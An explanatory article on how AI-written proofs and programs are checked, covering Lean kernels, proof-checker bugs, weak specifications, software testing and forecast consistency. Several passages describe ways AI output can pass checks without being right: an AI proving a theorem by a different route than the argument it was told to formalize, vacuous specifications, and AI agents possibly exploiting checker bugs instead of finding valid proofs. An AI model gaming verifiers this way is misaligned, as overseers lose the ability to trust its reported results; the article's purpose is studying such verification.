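Compiling a Lean library means having Lean fill in the omitted detail and pass every proof to the kernel. Anyone can do this for a small library, but a large one needs powerful hardware. The Xena post reports that its author's own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had asked the author to look at. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

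Compiling somebody else's Lean code is also risky, because the code can perform arbitrary actions on the computer while it compiles. It could delete files, or tamper with Lean itself so that later checks can't be trusted. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The usual precaution is to compile the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

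The Riemann hypothesis library has 175,187 modules, or separate files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all of them compiled without error on the day of release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and all obtained the same raw proof, so the result cannot be due to one faulty machine or one dishonest witness.

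### Does the code prove that statement?

A library of seventeen million lines could easily contain a theorem with the right name and the wrong content. For example, the library might define the zeta function in its own way and prove something about that instead. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone the reader trusts writes a short file, called the challenge, which contains the statement and a placeholder for the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted library proves exactly this statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms.

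For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge file imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem is the same as Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, and found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

So the code proves the statement, but it may not follow the argument in an accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the theorem that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They included a wrong proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They instructed the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization,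 (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the written proof was correct.

This is to be expected from autoformalization. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that process compares the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

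The same thing happened, less dramatically, in research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function N⁻¹F in terms of a function F. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

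where ‖·‖ₘ is the largest size that a function and its derivatives up to order m reach. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. Both split F into waves, indexed by pairs k of whole numbers. Each derivative that F has makes its waves shrink by one more power of |k|. Taking m derivatives of the result uses up m powers, and the operation N⁻¹ uses up one more. The paper starts with m + 4, so it has three left and adds up terms of size about 1/|k|³. With pairs of whole numbers, any power above 2 gives a finite sum. The Lean proof assumes that F has one more derivative, so it has four powers left and adds up terms of size about 1/|k|⁴. This sum is also finite, but the extra assumption makes the lemma weaker.

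Bastounis and colleagues found a second lemma where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They argue that Lean has not checked the paper's own lemmas, and that the paper needs peer review like any other. They do not claim that the lemmas are false.

None of this affects the formal theorem, which the Lean code shows to be correct, as the same paper acknowledges. The functions in question have derivatives of every order, so a proof can use five where another uses four. Someone who wants to know whether blow-up occurs can rely on the Lean proof, but it doesn't justify reusing the paper's four-derivative lemma in other work. For mathematicians who want to know why a theorem holds, millions of lines of valid code are also a poor substitute for an argument they can follow.

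### Is the proof valid?

Finally, the kernel could have been wrong to accept the proof, either because Lean's logic contains a contradiction or because the program that implements that logic has a bug.

Hales gives historical reasons to trust the logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction, by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Mathematicians avoided the contradiction either by adopting axioms for set theory that don't allow such a set, or by using type theory, in which it can't even be written down. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in one would therefore turn up in the other, and no one has found a contradiction in set theory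 in a century.

The match with the current version of Lean is less exact. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) notes that an earlier proof of Lean's consistency doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, the current version, because Lean 4 added features to the kernel. Carneiro also found an error in a different part of that earlier work, so some supposed theorems about Lean's logic are conjectures again. The error didn't affect the consistency result, but it shows that written proofs about proof assistants can contain errors, like other written proofs.

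Bugs are the more practical worry. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel was missing a check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have been used to "prove" anything. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean's logic was sound, and ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug.

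The standard protection is to have several kernels, written by different people, check the same proof, so that a false proof has to pass all of them. This worked badly for the Collatz disproof, which also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but an outdated version accepted the proof because of a different bug, which the developers had fixed in a newer version a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, so its errors were correlated with the official kernel's.

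Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws a harsher conclusion. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. Such checkers need the complete proof in stored form, and these files are huge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up more than 61 gigabytes. Other systems, such as Isabelle, don't need to store proofs. They let only a small protected part of the program create theorems, and it can do so only by applying the rules of logic. Paulson compares the stored proof to a spare car that one tows everywhere, and that turns out not to start when the first car breaks down. (Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson readily admits.)

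Evidence against this view came in the following weeks, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's AI models to search for more bugs in the kernel. The postmortem and the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) record how other checkers handled the bugs he found.

| Bugs, by date of report or release | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The Collatz bug (28 July) | Current nanoda unaffected, lean4lean affected |
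| Several found by Selsam (by 1 August) | nanoda caught all of them |
| First of three in the September release | nanoda caught it |
| Second of three | nanoda missed it, lean4lean probably did not have it |
| Third of three | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own software were unaffected |

For each of these bugs, at least one other checker seems to have been immune. Paulson could reply that people built these false proofs on purpose, and that no independent checker has yet saved anyone from a false theorem in practice, and both points seem right. Independent checkers matter most when whoever writes a proof, human or AI, might look for a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. But the models are clearly able to, so it would be unwise to assume they won't.

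A checker can also read a stored proof as plain data on a clean computer, without running any of the author's code. Paulson's comparison leaves out this advantage, but de Moura counts it among the main benefits of stored proofs, and the checks on the Riemann hypothesis used it.

### Checkers that come with a proof

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two such checkers. Anthropic's Claude built the first, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from sets, so it can't accept a proof of "False" unless set theory is inconsistent. (A theorem of Kurt Gödel makes some such assumption unavoidable.) The proof deals with both flaws in Lean's logic and programming mistakes in the checker.

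Relying on con-leche still means trusting other software. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could in theory have let through a mistake in that proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now be accepted only if it triggered the same flaw in two unrelated sets of software tools, which is very unlikely.

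The Riemann hypothesis was a demanding first test. By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

- con-leche accepted the whole proof, all 1,468,418 declarations of it, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.
- nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.
- lean4lean passed all but five of the 175,187 modules at first. Those five had reached a limit on the number of computation steps, and passed once Sutherland raised it.
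- The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to give a verdict, because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The con-leche that accepted it was a newer version.
- Lean's official kernel was still working through the exported proof.

By the next day the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the exported proof. The result doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of AI-written mathematics, although Claude wrote con-leche and Sutherland used Claude to run the checks. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, others have rerun the checks, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can do the same. This also partly answers the objection that trusting Lean is an appeal to authority.

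After all this, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could pass only if kernels written in several programming languages, including two kernels that have been proved correct, shared a flaw, or if the statement contained a mistake that experts had missed after examining it for more than a year. Both are possible, but far less likely than a mistake in a typical published proof.

Proofs are growing faster than the means of checking them. One Lean repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura expects the current method, which exports a whole proof and rechecks it from the beginning, to fail at that size. Lean's developers are working on checkers that only need to check what has changed.

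## How can AI-written programs be checked when the right output is unknown?

Lean can also check theorems about programs. If someone proves that a program meets its specification on every possible input, nobody needs to know the right output for any of them. Most software has no such proof, so people test it on a sample of inputs and look for errors. Both methods require a precise definition of an error, and a bad program can pass if that definition is wrong.

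### Proving that a sorting program works

Here is a short program that sorts a list of numbers:

1. Start with an empty list called *result*.
2. Take the numbers from the input one at a time. Insert each into *result* just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none.
3. When the input runs out, return *result*.

Given 3, 1, 2, the program builds up (3), then (1, 3), then (1, 2, 3).

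Its specification has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, in this case that every item is a number. (Many programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for results such as 0/0. It is neither smaller nor larger than anything, so a list containing it has no proper order.) The postcondition is what must be true of the output whenever the precondition holds.

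Proving the postcondition for lists of every length requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through step 2 and after each pass. Here the invariant is that *result* is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far.

- Before the first pass, *result* is empty and the program has taken no numbers, so the invariant holds.
- If it holds before a pass, it holds after it, because the new number goes in after everything that isn't larger and before everything that is.
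- After the last pass the program has taken every number, so *result* is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input.

The loop must also end, and it does, because each pass uses up one number.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets such a specification, so someone has to come up with the invariants. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, authors write the invariants into the program and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, authors usually have to write more of the proof themselves, and Lean's kernel checks it.

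If the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. If the postcondition also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can still satisfy it by returning all zeros. The postcondition has to require both that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input, containing each number the same number of times.

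Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, include this condition in their specification for a harder exercise, which is to sort every third item of a list and leave the others in place. Without the condition, a program could put a zero in every third position and still meet the specification. A proof checker would accept the proof that it does, because that proof would be valid.

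### How well AI writes programs with proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where AI writes code from an ordinary description without a proof. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

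Those results are from September 2025, and AI has since become much better at this. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *CLEVER* (2025) set tasks in Lean, while *VeriContest* (2026) uses Rust solutions to programming-contest problems. The first models tested on these benchmarks proved very little. The later results in the table come from Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

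| Benchmark and task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: prove that given programs meet given specifications | 4.9% (OpenAI o3, May 2025) | 160 of 189 proved, 23 disproved (Aristotle, December 2025) |
| CLEVER: write specification, program and proof | 1 of 161 (2025) | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026) |
| VeriContest: prove that given programs meet given specifications | 13.95% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | All 1,007 (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

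The two VeriContest results aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, in Verus, whereas Claude wrote its proofs in Lean and could submit each one up to 40 times. It rarely needed to, since 71% passed at the first submission. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. (Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier they used.)

For these proofs, the models received specifications that experts had reviewed. When GPT-5.5 had to write its own specifications from the problem descriptions, it succeeded on 48% of the problems, although it wrote correct programs for 92%. So in 2026, writing down what a program should do may be harder than proving that the program does it.

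### When the specification is wrong

Human-written specifications have mistakes too. VERINA had at least two authors review each of its 189 entries, and every reference program and specification passed its tests. Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, still showed that in 23 entries the program violates the specification on some input. One of these programs returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, 4 and 1 are tied, and the specification required an order that the program didn't follow. Harmonic blames the specification here, but a disproof alone doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong.

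As with theorem statements, a specification that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strict. Sosso and colleagues used AI to audit CLEVER's 161 reference specifications and found mistakes in 80, all of which the CLEVER team accepted. Fifteen of the flawed specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". For instance, "if the list isn't empty, the output is its largest number" might become "the list isn't empty and the output is its largest number", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Attempts to write programs and prove them correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For 34 of the 80 or so, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

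The audit also changes how to interpret Claude's result of 59 out of 161. Claude wrote a defensible specification, a program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 solvable entries. Two of the four impossible entries depend on open mathematical questions. One requires a program about Collatz sequences, and proving that the program always stops would mean proving the Collatz conjecture.

Sometimes a program is verified against hardly any specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating programs with Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs the method produced for one set of exercises, but only 5.3% of those had a postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing about whether its answer was right. The paper's own system requires every program to have a postcondition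 that refers to a separate specification, but 11% of the proved programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. In one example, a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero, so the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Testing specifications on wrong answers can reveal which ones are too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turns specifications into programs that accept or reject a proposed output. Suppose the task is to find where 20 first occurs in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the position of some 20 also accepts 3, so testing it with 3 reveals the mistake. Many of the test inputs come from a contest site where programmers tried to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini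 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed on 77.8% of 581 tasks. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of running them missed 26% of the failures.

Such scores are probably too high, because the tests can also miss mistakes. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added many more wrong outputs to VERINA's tests, choosing ones that flawed specifications had accepted. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 69% to 44%.

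### What the proofs of lean-zip left out

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, along with proofs that it works. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The theorem is useful because nobody has to know what the compressed file should look like. But it isn't enough on its own, since a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself.

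*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) had Claude test lean-zip, a program verified in Lean, by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up when it learned the code was verified. In 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs.

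The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the data inside, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made it run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered this part of the program.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into the space, overwriting the memory after it. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and lean-zip's proofs could not have caught it because they assume that the runtime works.

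The proved code did very well here. According to kirancodes.me, something similar happened in 2011, when a tool called Csmith tested the C compiler CompCert with random programs and found bugs only in the compiler's unproved parts. But users run the whole program, including the parts without proofs.

### Testing without expected outputs

Fuzzing works without known correct outputs, but it finds only crashes and memory errors. Property-based testing also uses random inputs but checks for more. To test a sorting program, a tester generates thousands of random lists and checks that each output is in order and is a permutation of its input. This is the same postcondition as before, tested on a sample instead of proved for every list. Testing takes much less work than a proof but finds fewer errors. Another team used property-based testing on CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 of them, compared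 with the 80 that Sosso and colleagues found.

Metamorphic testing compares the program's outputs for related inputs. For example, sin x = sin(π − x) for every x. Suppose an AI writes a sine program that uses the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. For x = 1.2 it returns 0.9327, and a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can't tell whether that is right. For π − 1.2, or about 1.9416, it returns 0.9516. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong. In fact both are, because the true value is 0.9320. The tester has to allow for tiny differences, because computers round π.

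A program that always returns 0 passes this test, as does one that returns twice the sine. A second relation, sin² x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches both. The self-tester for remainders, described earlier, works similarly, but it comes with a proof that a program which keeps passing is very probably right on most inputs. Most metamorphic tests have no such proof, but they work for programs that are much harder to specify than sine. For example, a route planner should never find a faster route after a user adds a stop.

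Differential testing means running two programs for the same task on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Serbanuta and colleagues needed it because their proofs are about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so a faulty translation could make a proof worthless. They ran both versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases in total, and the outputs always matched.

Some systems keep comparing programs' outputs after testing. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. Other systems run three or more versions and take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this approach again because AI has made extra versions cheap.

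### Programs that fail together

Agreement between two programs is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

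Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of the same tests, though independence would predict less than one shared failure for this pair.

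The students had made the same mistakes, often subtle ones, without copying from each other. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not hold for other problems, and that N-version programming may still help, though less than it would if programs failed independently. Their figures are also somewhat pessimistic for differential testing. Each program produced 241 results per test, and a failure meant that at least one was wrong, so two failing programs could still have disagreed, which would have revealed the error. This can't happen when the output is a single yes or no, because two wrong programs then give the same answer.

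AI-written versions are unlikely to be more independent than these. If one model writes them all, the same mistake could appear in every version.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Programs written by AI often pass their tests but are still wrong. Bai and colleagues raised the number of correct input-output pairs in VERINA from about six per problem to 370. The number of problems for which GPT-5.5 wrote a passing program fell from 183 of 189 (96.8%) to 163 (86.2%). So about one in nine of the programs that pass the smaller set of tests seems to be wrong, though some of the failures may come from errors in the reference programs that supplied the expected outputs. *VeriBench*, another benchmark for proofs about code, notes that each stronger set of tests keeps exposing bugs in programs that had passed the one before.

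A simple calculation shows how much a clean run of tests can establish. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing that a program fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

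The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students had to pass 200 tests, which could only show that a program's failure rate was below 1.5%. The worst program failed about 1% of the time, and a program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The rule assumes that the tests come from the conditions in which people will use the program. Someone who tested lean-zip on millions of ordinary archives would almost certainly never come across a 156-byte file that lists exabytes of contents, but an attacker could send one immediately. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a metamorphic relation exposes only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high.

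The tests must also be independent. Serbanuta and colleagues' 19,555 matching cases come from only 105 programs, and one bad translation could cause errors in many of a program's cases. Treating the cases as independent would put the rate of translation errors below about 1.5 in 10,000, but counting programs gives a bound of about 3%, which would allow about 30 bad translations among the 1,007. That bound also assumes that the 105 programs are typical, and they may not be, because they were the ones that the test software could run.

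The most critical software cannot practically be tested for long enough to show that it meets its reliability target. A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the rule of three would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reject the shortcut of writing several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because it assumes that the versions fail independently and no experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

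## What do agreement and contradiction between answers show?

Contradictions between forecasts can reveal errors before the outcome is known, which is useful because the event may be years away and can't be repeated to count how often a forecast fails. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 35% chance of winning an election by at least one point and a 40% chance of winning by at least five. Every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so the second figure can't be higher than the first. At least one of them is wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about the candidate.

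If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and both may be. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, because two consistent answers can both be wrong. It can still be evidence that they are right, though weaker evidence when the answers tend to be wrong in the same cases, as Knight and Leveson's programs were.

### Contradictions that anyone can see

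*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test for models that may outperform the people evaluating them. If some inputs satisfy a relation P, the correct answers to them must satisfy a relation Q. A model whose answers to those inputs violate Q has made at least one mistake, and the evaluator only has to understand P and Q to detect it. These are the metamorphic relations used in software testing, applied to questions that no person can answer reliably.

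Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check. When the team bred positions to provoke contradictions, it found up to nine times as many large ones as it did by random sampling, so a low count may only mean that the testing was not thorough.

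The team also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases in which the models broke each rule badly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
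| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the bad violations of the rewording rule. Both models are long out of date, but GPT-4 improved little on the last and hardest rule.

Bail decisions also lack an answer key, because nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, it denied bail to the original suspect but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. That 5% rate is far lower than the rate in the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the other decisions were right, since a model that denied bail to everyone would produce no contradictions in this test.

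### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question passes the first two rules in the table but is useless. Among real models, more consistent forecasters might still be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules and a measure based on betting. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and will bet at those odds, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

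The measure is the profit that such a gambler could guarantee in a particular kind of betting market. For an event with forecast p, and a forecast q that the event won't happen, it equals

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when the forecasts p and q add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also ten points away from 1, but the measure is higher, about 0.057, because a ten-point error matters more when a forecast is close to certain. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

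Paleka and colleagues then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. Across the models, breaking the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated strongly with worse forecasts, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. All ten rules together gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, which predicts forecasting skill slightly better than errors on a general knowledge exam do (0.55 and 0.38). But the comparison used variants of only eight models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

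If inconsistency caused the bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues had a program adjust a model's forecasts until they satisfied a chosen rule. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Newer models still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search, asking each question separately, and found plenty of contradictions. Two methods that removed them completely changed the Brier score by −2.8% and +4.0%, a slight improvement and a slight deterioration. What helped more was training another model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement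 was only 2.7%. A contradiction seems to be most useful as a reason to look at the evidence again. (Simply averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%, so extra computation probably accounts for some of the gain.)

Accuracy may affect consistency more than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although that wasn't the aim of the training. Researchers disagree somewhat about how common contradictions still are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models understood mutually exclusive and nested events, and calls this ability "largely mature". But a model can understand these relations and still give answers that violate them when it sees only one question at a time, as Yuan's forecaster did.

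### Ways to measure agreement

Self-consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when sampled repeatedly on one question. If 40 of 50 samples give the answer 204, the self-consistency is 0.8. Software can also return the most common answer, which tends to be right more often than a single sample.

Counting identical answers doesn't work for free text, where "Paris" and "It's the French capital" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy solves this by first sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning, usually by having a model judge whether each of two answers implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

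H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose that, of ten answers to the question of when the United States entered the Second World War, seven mean 1941, two mean 1942 and one means 1939. The entropy is then about 1.16 bits. If all ten mean the same year, it is 0.

It is also 0 if all ten answers mean 1942, which is wrong. Neither measure can detect a mistake that a model makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) therefore has a second model read the first one's answer, and measures how unlikely each token is according to the second model. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the score is the inverse, 10. A high score means that the second model would probably have written something else. The second model doesn't have to write an answer, so the check takes much less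 computation than repeated sampling.

A common score for such a signal is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. On multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge exam, the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59 and the second model's surprise averaged 0.73. On trivia questions, the second model's advantage sometimes disappeared. In one case, a model's surprise at its own answers scored 0.89, while a second model's surprise at them scored 0.77. All of these models were very small by current standards.

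### Why independence matters

The case for trusting majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With nine voters who are each right only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 90% of the time.

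Repeated samples from one model don't influence each other, but they all come from the same probabilities, so the majority answer shows which answer the model is most likely to give. If a model gives the same wrong date 70% of the time, taking more samples only makes that date more certain to be the majority answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much this matters for rough numerical estimates, such as how many objects fit in a container. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and expressed each error in powers of ten. They split it into the model's overall bias μ, a further error that all its answers to that question share, and random noise. If A is the variance of the shared error between questions and B the variance of the noise, the average of N answers has an expected squared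 error of

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the typical model, A was about 91% of A + B, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by just 1.7%. The error would have fallen by 74–79% if the model's answers to each question had been right on average. All 15 models also shared a bias toward overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. The typical model switched from overestimating to underestimating at around two million.

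Agreement between answers can also be a poor guide to correctness on multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers that 53 students collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. One of the two tests was GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Share of GPQA results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among those |
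|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The larger model's answers agreed with each other more often, but their agreement was a weaker sign that they were correct, and the model was no more accurate overall. Ding found a similar pattern in a separate, much smaller check of Anthropic's Claude models, which used 48 questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level.

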